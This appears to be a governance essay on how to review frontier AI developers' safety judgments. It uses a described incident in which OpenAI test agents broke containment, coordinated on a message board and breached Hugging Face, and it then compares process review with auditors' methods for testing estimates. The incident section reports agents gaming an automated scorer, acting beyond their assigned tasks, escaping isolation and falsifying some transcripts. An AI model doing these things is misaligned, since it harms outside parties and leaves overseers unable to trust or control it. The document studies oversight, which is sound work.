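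OpenAI's public documents give little guidance on when staff must stop a test. In the Preparedness Framework, the company commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. Agents moving through a network meant to contain them would seem to meet that standard. The Frontier Governance Framework refers to an internal incident response plan, which sets out how staff should rate an incident's severity and whom to notify. A reviewer would need that plan to know whether the on-call staff broke a rule or used their discretion badly.

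The staff had traced the activity to a service outside the agents' assigned targets. They may still have had a reasonable explanation, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking and they may have believed that the agents remained contained. A process reviewer would ask whether they knew about the observations in May, whether they had authority to stop the run, and what reasons they recorded, but OpenAI's report does not provide the answers.

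Stopping the run on June 27 would probably not have prevented the breach by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after OpenAI had shut down the compromised service, and they escaped through a different flaw. Telling senior staff about the messages might have made more difference. OpenAI acknowledged that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. They allowed cyber tests to resume on July 7 without this information, although they knew that agents had taken over the service. A reviewer should examine the decision to resume testing separately from the one on June 27.

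OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a post published the same day, it wrote "should have" instead. "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" comes closer to admitting a mistake. Even so, because OpenAI now knows about the breach, it may judge its staff more harshly than their information in June justified. A reviewer can consider the alert and the observations in May without relying on hindsight, because they were available before the breach. But it would be unfair to assume that any one person had connected them.

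OpenAI has since left its staff less discretion. It said on August 18 that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. A reviewer could check compliance with this instruction far more easily than whether an on-call engineer judged well. It would be wrong to apply the instruction to what staff did on June 27, because they did not have it then.

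### What the outside assessment concluded

OpenAI brought in two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted. This was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

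They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Errors in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Early news accounts reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, so a reviewer could not fully rely on these records.

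The assessment by Wijk and colleagues did not judge OpenAI's staff. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the assessment to events between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly wider scope, starting on June 26, but almost all their transcripts date from July 7 or later. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit. The assessment is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it does not independently evaluate the decision to let the June test continue.

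The terms of the work also affect how much weight it deserves. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the work's basic scope and terms. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also admitted that, while drafting, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stood by their findings.

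### What the July breach reveals about the February decision

Both models in the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of it, came after GPT-5.3-Codex. The breach showed that they could act without human direction for days, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so in February.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially thinks there was a 30% chance that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Later models would certainly have it by July if GPT-5.3-Codex did, and rapid progress would give them an 80% chance even if it did not. Out of 100 such cases, later models would have the ability in 86 (30 + 56), and GPT-5.3-Codex would have had it in 30 of those. Learning that later models had the ability by July should therefore raise the reviewer's estimate only from 30% to about 35%. The breach does show that the danger the disputed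 safeguards were meant to address was real, but OpenAI had not denied that in February.

The breach raises a stronger question about whether OpenAI had the required safeguards in place in July. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's own reading, its framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

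OpenAI could reply that a test is not a "deployment", or that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy before the breach. A reviewer assessing the first reply would have to interpret the word "deployment". The test was large, since ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. The second reply again depends on what the company knew at the time, and the agents' activity in May and June would count against it.

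### Whether the models had reached Critical

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first, discussed earlier in connection with Astra, is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

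Several outside experts, including Calvin and Johnston, thought the models in the July breach had met this definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the phrase might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. On August 7, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High but gave no rating for the unreleased research model.

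The second condition fits the breach better, since the agents planned the attack themselves. A reviewer would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel. The definition also refers to "a model" and does not address many copies of a model working together. Hundreds of agents carried out the breach, and Wijk and colleagues found that together they reached milestones none could have managed alone. It seems reasonable to count what many copies can do together, because an attacker could run many copies too.

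OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, but this does not affect whether the models were Critical, because the framework calls for measuring what a model can do when it almost never refuses. OpenAI later argued that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been safe to release, but the models could still have been Critical.

OpenAI used the Critical rating for the first time with Astra, which it says was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that another model in the Astra family had gained administrator access inside OpenAI's systems on July 19. A reviewer would want to know how much that incident contributed to OpenAI's August 7 statement that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

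By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke into a browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This evidence is more direct than the July breach because OpenAI chose the targets and knew how well protected they were.

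It is harder to judge whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required. After the breach, it paused certain training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 7, it paused only those activities involving the Astra model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

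In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that rating out. If it had applied the same reasoning in August, it would have treated Astra as Critical from August 7, and the duty to halt would have applied until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it had specified them for the work it allowed to continue, and that a complete stop would also have prevented safety testing. A reviewer would have to find out when the company settled on its new standards and whether they were strict enough for a Critical model. Judging their strictness would mean assessing mitigation adequacy as well as adherence.

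The framework was out of date by then. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The rewrite OpenAI announced on August 18 is meant to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, but on September 1 the company still rated Astra using the 2025 definition. A company that rewrites its rules while applying them may be learning from experience or making compliance easier. A reviewer could compare the two versions and check whether the new one would have required OpenAI to act differently in August.

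### What authorities have done

Within weeks of the breach, state attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, August 4, 2026). This criticism concerns how the company set up the tests, so it would stand even if the on-call staff had acted reasonably on June 27. The coalition also believes that OpenAI may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A case under those laws would not depend on which of OpenAI's frameworks SB 53 enforces.

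Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August as part of an investigation, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. The European Commission has asked OpenAI for information about the breach. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on any of the three decisions.

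## The case for judging how the decision was made

Supporters of process review would assess OpenAI's disputed judgments by asking whether its staff gathered the evidence they could reasonably get, considered the alternatives and reasoned carefully. Whether the staff turned out to be right would not count for or against them.

The argument from fairness is that a developer controls how many tests it runs and whom it consults, but not whether a skilled attacker tries its model. Punishing a careful developer for bad luck teaches it nothing useful, and sparing a careless one because nothing went wrong teaches it that it can get away with carelessness. A process review could in principle catch the careless releases that happen to cause no harm, and catch the rest before they hurt anyone.

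The other argument is that reviewers may be able to recognize a careless decision even though they usually know less about the technology than the developer does. An official who cannot tell whether a biology test measures anything useful can still establish that nobody consulted a virologist, or that managers had an hour to read a 200-page report. But a reviewer needs some expertise to notice what is missing. Only someone who knows that developers can build a version of a model that does not refuse requests would ask why OpenAI did not use such a version on a particular test.

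### The business judgment rule

Process review has its longest history in company law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues must rebut that presumption, usually by showing gross negligence in how the directors reached their decision.

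The best-known case in which shareholders succeeded is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. He chose the price himself, based on what a buyer could finance with debt rather than what the company was worth. He called a board meeting for the next day without telling most of the directors why. They heard him speak for 20 minutes, had no documents and approved the sale after about two hours. He signed the agreement that evening without having read it.

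In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Justice Horsey wrote for the majority of Delaware's Supreme Court that the directors had been grossly negligent in approving the sale of their company for $55 a share. The directors defended the decision by citing the large premium and what they had learned over the following four months. Horsey rejected this defense, holding that the court should consider only information reasonably available on the day of the vote. The decision looked good by its results, since shareholders later approved the sale with 69.9% of shares in favor and 7.25% against, but the court condemned it because the directors had no sound basis for thinking that $55 was fair. The true value of the shares still mattered for the remedy, because the directors owed damages only if it was more than $55.

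In 2009, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered the opposite situation, a decision that ended in heavy losses. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors over the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. They argued that the directors had ignored warning signs such as rising foreclosures and the bankruptcy of several lenders. The court dismissed these claims because the shareholders had not alleged facts suggesting bad faith. Citigroup had risk controls, and a board committee that oversaw risk had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The court reasoned that a huge loss can result from a poor assessment of risk or from a sound assessment and bad luck, and that judges can hardly tell which in hindsight. According to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), the only surviving claim concerned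 a $68 million severance package for the former chief executive.

The Citigroup ruling does not show that the directors judged well, because the court dismissed the claims before a trial could test whether those 23 committee meetings improved any decision. The court also quoted an earlier Delaware opinion, *Caremark*, which holds that directors are not liable even for a decision that a judge considers "stupid" or "irrational", provided that they used a rational process or acted in good faith. A developer that held meetings and kept minutes would find this standard easy to meet.

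Delaware's judges defend such leniency mainly by arguing that courts are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions and that investors benefit when managers take risks. The first argument applies at least as well to frontier AI, but the second applies badly, because shareholders choose to invest and share in the gains, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack do neither. Legislators could therefore copy Delaware's focus on process without its low standard of care. The EU's AI Act already does something like this by allowing fines for ordinary negligence.

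Even the Van Gorkom ruling had little lasting force. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* calls it the only case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care. The cost of directors' liability insurance rose sharply, and legislators let companies waive such damages in their charters, which is now standard practice. According to the casebook, it is doubtful that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today. Boards also began routinely buying "fairness opinions", in which an investment bank judges whether a price is fair. Such an opinion may inform the directors or merely protect them. Trans Union's finance chief testified that his team had tried to "search for ways to justify a price", the behavior critics of process review fear.

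### Judgment frameworks in accounting

Accountants also make many judgments that nobody can verify at the time, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will fail to repay. In February 2008, an advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a framework for making and reviewing these judgments. According to *CIFiR Proposal Relating to Judgments Made by Financial Statement Preparers and Auditors* (2008), the committee wanted the SEC to adopt the framework for accounting and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, to adopt a similar one for auditing.

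Under the SEC Advisory Committee (2008) proposal, accountants begin with the substance and business purpose of a transaction and the facts reasonably available. They then study the relevant standards, compare reasonable alternatives and explain their choice. They should bring in people with the right expertise, check that their data and assumptions are reliable, and treat similar transactions alike. They should also consider how other companies handle the question, spend enough time on it and document their reasoning.

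The committee later dropped the formal framework and asked the two regulators to publish policy statements on how they evaluate judgments. Hamilton (2008), in *Final report of SEC advisory committee*, reports that these statements were to emphasize records made at the time, so that reviewers would consider the same facts the company had. But reviewers were also to ask whether the company's approach was consistent with current practice and whether its conclusions met investors' needs. Because that last question is about the conclusion itself, a company could complete every step and still fail if its conclusion was no use to investors.

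The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, issued its own guidance in 2022 because poor judgment was among the most significant problems it regularly found in audits (FRC, 2022). The FRC's *Professional Judgement Framework* has four components. The first is the auditor's mindset. An auditor should be alert to bias and willing to challenge what management says. The second is the process of making the judgment. The auditor recognizes that a situation calls for judgment, defines the question, gathers information, weighs the options, and reaches and records a conclusion. The other two components are consulting colleagues or specialists and dealing with conditions that can distort judgment, such as tight deadlines.

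According to the FRC's *Professional Judgement Guidance Expectations Paper* (2022), the guidance is meant to be persuasive, not prescriptive. The FRC predicted that wide use by firms would improve audits, but that prediction is not evidence that it did. Reviewers in accounting also have aids that reviewers in frontier AI do not yet have. Auditors see many companies making similar judgments under detailed standards, and for some estimates they calculate their own figure for comparison. A reviewer of a capability threshold has only a handful of developers to compare, and each wrote its own threshold.

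### Decision quality

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who named the field of decision analysis in the 1960s, gave a more exact account of a good process. He considered a decision good if it follows logically from the alternatives a person sees, the information they have and their preferences, and an outcome good if the person likes it. Someone who refuses a bet with excellent odds and small stakes may therefore have decided badly even if the bet would have lost.

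*Decision Quality* (2016), a book by Carl Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer, lists six requirements for a good decision: a suitable frame (the right question, with the right scope), creative alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and a commitment to act. The book compares these to links in a chain, because one serious weakness can spoil the decision even if the rest is done well. For example, a company may test an AI system thoroughly and still decide badly because it never considered delaying the release.

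Judging how a decision was made lets a reviewer find some errors without knowing the right answer. The developer in the earlier example thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it should act when the probability that a model is above the threshold exceeds 10%. If it recorded a probability of 15% but treated the model as safe, it contradicted its own stated beliefs and values. A reviewer could show this even if the model later proved harmless.

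Howard's definition has a serious gap as a standard for regulation, because it takes the decision-maker's preferences as given. A company that cared little about deaths outside its own offices could run terrible risks and still be acting consistently with its preferences. The law therefore has to limit which values a developer may use. A reviewer also has to ask whether the developer's information was good enough, because a developer can reason consistently from a careless estimate.

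### Proposals for AI developers

Proposals for applying process review to AI differ in what a reviewer would examine. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* starts from the developer's own commitments. The simplest method it describes is to grade each commitment directly, perhaps as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This requires few resources, but the grade for a vague commitment depends heavily on how the reviewer interprets it.

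A reviewer can use a list of controls, specific measures that support each commitment. If a developer promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named people to monitor it and a quarterly review of likely threats. The reviewer tests a random sample of the controls and marks each one as met or not met. This makes omissions easy to find, but a developer could pass every check with a safety case that was wrong.

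The method closest to a full process review grades how mature each process is, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* applies this scale to a developer's commitment to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, the developer makes few forecasts or none. At level 3, it makes them consistently and uses them in management decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters and a reviewer can recalculate the scores, so the reviewer is also judging results.

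Judging how a decision was made is less useful if the reviewer sees only documents written for outsiders. The same proposal ranks sources by how much they reveal, from organization charts and board minutes to system logs and the reviewer's own tests. Interviews and internal messages can reveal habits that no policy mentions. They also bring security risks, and staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive conversations elsewhere. The proposal predicts that reviews will improve compliance, citing research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. That research does not show that the audited companies made better decisions about rare, severe risks.

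Entity-based regulation would give reviewers authority over the company as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should apply to large developers, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and focus on their procedures. They argue that some of the worst risks come from how a company operates rather than from the properties of any one model. For example, a company might guard a dangerous algorithm badly, fail to vet new staff or quietly abolish an internal check. If the law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

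The Hugging Face breach supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. The important decisions that summer were how to isolate a test and whether to resume it, not whether to release a model. They suggest that developers could report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks. They mention other possible duties, such as appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, but do not endorse any particular set. Their proposal therefore specifies whom a reviewer may examine but not what counts as a careful decision.

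A well-written file may also hide the fact that nobody in charge understood it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this danger is growing, because developers work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent safety case that no human has thought through. They propose two documents. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the safety argument holds together, what evidence supports it and which simplifications are close enough to the truth for the decision. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand the matter well enough to decide and gives evidence.

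The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself and the choice of how to frame it. For each, decision-makers would show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. A manager approving a release might have to predict how the safety case would change if attackers got past the model's refusals twice as often. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Van Gorkom could not have completed such a statement about an agreement he had never read.

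Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. They were able to produce the documents, and doing so led them to change the imagined system and its safety argument. They devised the tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone. It is still unknown whether such tests can distinguish a manager who understands from one coached by staff.

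Martino Lena's proposal addresses choices that developers never present as choices. The EU's AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, where developers must make value judgments. Developers would state what they decided at each point and on what principle. The list would let officials compare companies and ask outliers to explain their decisions, without dictating what those decisions should be. Martino Lena includes both technical decisions and corporate ones, such as Anthropic's choice not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

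This would make it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward choice, because the reviewer would see the blank. It would help less with kinds of choices officials had not anticipated, which are likely to be common while the technology changes quickly. Companies might also converge on the same convenient answer, so that none stood out for the reviewer to question.

### A record for a threshold decision

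These ideas suggest what a developer should record when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The record should first name the people involved. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people they assign enough staff, money, information and computing power.

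The table shows an example record for OpenAI's scoring of refusals on the tacit-knowledge test. The test scores are real, but the other entries are invented.

| When staff write it | Entry | Example | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Question | Can the model answer at least 48 of the 60 questions? | Did anyone change the question after seeing the scores? |
| Before the test | People | Names for each of the four responsibilities | Did they have enough time and authority? |
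| Before the test | Options | Count refusals as failures, count them as successes, leave them out, or test a version that does not refuse | Did staff overlook a reasonable option? |
| Before the test | Values | A miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm | Does the developer use similar values in other decisions? |
| After the test | Evidence | 38 correct answers and 16 refusals | Could staff easily have learned more? |
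| After the test | Probability | 25% that the model could answer at least 10 of the 16 | Who made the estimate, and did others disagree? |
| After the test | Decision | Treat the model as above the threshold | Does this follow from the probability and values? |
| After the test | Dissent | A biologist objects that this scoring makes the results less informative | Did managers answer the objection? |
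| After the test | Reason to reopen | New results from a version that does not refuse | Did the developer reopen the question when they arrived? |

With these values, the developer should act if its estimate is above 10%, so an estimate of 25% supports its decision. The order of the entries matters as much as their content, because a developer that chooses its scoring rule after seeing the results can pick one that gives the answer it wants. Dated entries would also help with disputes like the one over OpenAI's February decision, where it matters whether the company adopted its reading of the framework before or after it needed that reading.

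A full record of every small choice would make the important ones hard to find. The SEC committee's proposal let effort and documentation vary with a judgment's complexity and importance, and the same should hold here. Developers may also hesitate to write frankly, since a record showing that they knew of a danger could become evidence of negligence in court. A reviewer could reduce this fear by giving credit for recorded doubts that the developer took seriously, though no reviewer can bind every court.

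### Good reasons for bad decisions

Critics object that process review rewards paperwork, because a company that wants to release a model will find respectable reasons for doing so and have its lawyers help write them. Psychologists have tested a version of this worry by comparing people who must justify how they made a judgment (process accountability) with people who are judged only on whether it was right (outcome accountability).

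Early studies supported judging people on their process. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that process accountability made people less willing to keep putting money into a failing product they had chosen. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who expected to justify their procedure gave better-calibrated probability estimates. Those who answered only for outcomes did not improve, and their judgments became noisier.

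*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that such benefits depend on the conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and process, and have a legitimate reason for asking. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it. If they learn of the review only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have done.

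The critics are therefore right about reviews in which a company is first asked for its reasons after it has made a decision. OpenAI's argument about long-range autonomy would be an example of such after-the-fact reasoning if the company first made it while drafting the system card. Requiring companies to record their reasons beforehand should work better. But frontier developers only partly meet Lerner and Tetlock's other conditions. They often know that a regulator wants caution, so they may learn to sound cautious in their records without making cautious decisions. They also may not regard the regulator as well informed.

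Process accountability has limits even under good conditions. In later experiments, reported in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) showed that it helped when people could simply add up separate pieces of evidence, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. Many threshold decisions involve this kind of dependence. For instance, skill at hacking is more dangerous in a model that can also work for days without help.

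The largest challenge to the early results came from a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters judged on outcomes were more accurate than those judged on process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge, and a mixture of the two gave some of both benefits. The forecasters received regular feedback, which helps people judged on outcomes to learn. AI developers get such feedback on some questions, such as when a model will pass a test, but rarely on whether a safeguard would stop a catastrophe. The tournament therefore supports adding outcome accountability where feedback is frequent enough, but offers weaker support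 for relying on it for rare disasters.

None of these experiments reproduces the pressure that critics have in mind. The participants answered as individuals, and no product worth billions of dollars depended on their answers. The studies show that accountability for process can make honest people think harder. They provide little evidence about a company that sets out to deceive, which might falsify its records or keep the real discussion out of them.

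An honest developer with a strong preference is a harder problem for process review, because it may never write anything false. Suppose it estimates a risk by multiplying four factors, such as the chance that an attacker tries and the chance that the safeguards fail. For each factor, it picks a value 30% below the most likely one but still within the range experts would accept. The final estimate is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of what the most likely values would give. A reviewer who checks each step separately may find every one reasonable. Requiring the developer to record a range for each factor would expose the pattern, but someone without the developer's preference would have to redo the estimate to learn how far off the total is.

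## The case for having the reviewer redo the judgment

The developer understated the risk by using four low factors. A reviewer who estimated it independently would get a result about four times as high and would know something was wrong. Re-performance can catch such errors because the reviewer answers the developer's question instead of grading the developer's reasons.

A careful, unbiased process can also reach an unsafe answer. A developer may consult the right experts, record every doubt and still be wrong that its safeguards will stop an attacker. If an attack succeeds, good records don't reduce the harm to its victims. Reviewing the process helps a regulator decide whether the developer deserves blame, but the regulator must also decide whether the model can stay on the market. For that, it needs to know whether the developer's answer was right.

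The developer earns the revenue from a release, but the public bears much of the risk if the judgment behind it is wrong. Even a conscientious company may therefore accept evidence that an outsider would find thin. A reviewer who redoes the judgment has less to gain from a particular answer. Re-performance can also expose a mistake before anyone is hurt, whereas a results review has to wait for the outcome.

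### How auditors test an accounting estimate

Financial auditors have long checked other people's estimates. An accounting estimate is an amount that a company must report but cannot observe directly, such as the cost of a pending lawsuit. The main international standard is ISA 540 (Revised), which the Philippines adopted in full in the AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has similar requirements in *AS 2501*. Under both standards, the auditor asks whether an estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules, since nobody can yet know whether it is correct.

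Auditors may test how management made an estimate, make their own estimate, look at later events, or combine these approaches.

Besides checking that managers followed a sensible procedure, an auditor testing management's work considers whether the method suits the purpose, repeats the calculations and checks that the data are relevant and reliable. The auditor also evaluates the important assumptions, including whether they fit with assumptions elsewhere in the business. A bank that expects house prices to rise when it estimates mortgage losses, but to fall when it plans its lending, would need to explain the inconsistency. Under *AS 2501*, the auditor evaluates assumptions in combination as well as individually, which would help expose the developer with four low factors.

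Auditors making an independent estimate can use their own methods, data and assumptions or borrow some of the company's, but they must test whatever they borrow. The result may be a single figure or a range. Under ISA 540, a range may include only amounts that the evidence supports and the auditor considers reasonable. If managers have not dealt properly with the uncertainty in their own estimate, the standard requires the auditor to ask them to do more work. If their response is inadequate, the auditor must make an independent estimate where practicable and consider whether the company's internal controls are deficient.

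Later events can help the auditor assess an estimate if they reveal conditions that already existed on the date of the estimate. A borrower's bankruptcy in January may show that the loan was already bad in December, or it may result from a fire on New Year's Day. The auditor has to consider what changed in between, and the longer the gap, the more is likely to have changed.

Auditors also look for bias across a company's estimates. Under ISA 540, management's judgments can indicate bias "even if they are individually reasonable". For example, a company's five estimates might each fall within an acceptable range, but all at the end that raises its profit. AS 2501 also directs auditors to consider the cumulative effect of changes in estimates, because small revisions in the same direction can add up.

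Auditors can be biased too. In *Audit Focus* (2025), PCAOB staff warned that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. ISA 540 requires auditors to design tests that neither favor confirming evidence nor exclude contradictory evidence.

### Looking back at earlier estimates

ISA 540 also requires auditors to compare a company's earlier estimates with what happened, or with later estimates of the same amounts. The comparison helps them decide where the current accounts are most likely to be wrong. If a bank has underestimated its loan losses for four years in a row, its auditor has reason to distrust the method and demand stronger evidence this year.

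Under the standard, the look-back is not meant to call into question earlier judgments that were "appropriate based on the information available at the time". A gap between the estimate and the outcome is therefore not necessarily a misstatement, but it may be one if it arose from information that managers had, or could reasonably have been expected to obtain, when they finalized the accounts. Without the second condition, a company could avoid a finding of misstatement by not seeking the information.

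Accounting rules treat a change in estimate differently from an error. Under the international standard IAS 8, a company that revises an estimate because of new information or developments adjusts its figures from then on. A company that misused or failed to use reliable information that it had or should have obtained has made an error, and must also correct its earlier accounts where practicable. Australia's version of the standard (AASB, 2019) likewise has separate rules for each.

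### A bank's loan losses

Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion for one year. Its managers expect 2% of the loans by value to default, and they expect the bank to lose 40% of the money in those loans. Their expected loss is $8 million ($1 billion × 2% × 40%).

The auditor finds that the arithmetic is right, but the 2% default rate is a ten-year average. Late payments have risen sharply in recent months. Using recent data, the auditor considers default rates of 2.5% to 3.5% reasonable, with losses of 40% to 50% in each default. This gives a range of $10 million to $17.5 million. Management's figure is $2 million below the bottom of that range, so the auditor asks for a correction, and the bank raises its estimate to $12 million.

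A year later, the bank has lost $20 million because a large local employer closed and many of its workers stopped repaying their loans. If the employer decided to close after the bank had finalized its accounts, and nobody could have foreseen it, the extra $8 million does not show that anyone judged badly. The bank should use what it has learned in its next estimate. But suppose the employer had announced the closure before the year ended, and a branch manager's report of it never reached the staff who made the estimate. Failing to use information the bank had is an error, and the bank must correct the old accounts. The loss is the same in both cases and falls outside the auditor's own range, so the size of the miss cannot show which case applies.

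### A model's capability threshold

A reviewer could take the same steps with a developer's claim that a model is below a capability threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60 out of 100 hacking tasks and the developer reports that its model solved 48.

The reviewer begins with the developer's method and data. The reviewer reads the records of the 52 failures and finds that a broken tool caused nine. Even if the model had solved all nine, its score would have been only 57, so the claim still holds. The reviewer then tests the model independently, with better tools and more attempts at each task. The model solves between 54 and 66 tasks, depending on how many attempts the reviewer allows.

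The developer's score is now outside the reviewer's range, as the bank's loan estimate was. But the bank was estimating an amount, while the developer has to decide whether its model is above or below a line. The reviewer's range includes scores on both sides of that line, so the reviewer can say that the developer has not established its claim, but not that the claim is false.

Three months after the release, an outside researcher publishes a new prompting method that gets the model to solve 72 tasks. Later evidence like this can be more informative about a model than about a loan, because borrowers' circumstances change, but if the developer has not altered the model, the ability was probably there all along. The developer should now treat the model as above the threshold. Whether its original judgment was an error depends on whether it could reasonably have found the method before the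 release. It probably could have if other researchers had already published something similar.

The reviewer would look for bias by comparing this decision with the developer's earlier ones. One debatable scoring choice that lowers a result is weak evidence of bias, but ten such choices across six models would be hard to explain as chance. The comparison with accounting does not extend to correcting errors, because a company can restate last year's accounts, but a developer cannot undo a year in which attackers had access to a model without adequate safeguards.

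### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest practice in frontier AI is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR rates how well Anthropic argued for each main claim and whether it provided adequate information. METR then states separately whether it agrees with the claim, so it can find that Anthropic reached the right answer for inadequate reasons.

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which the company examined whether its models might act against its intentions and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

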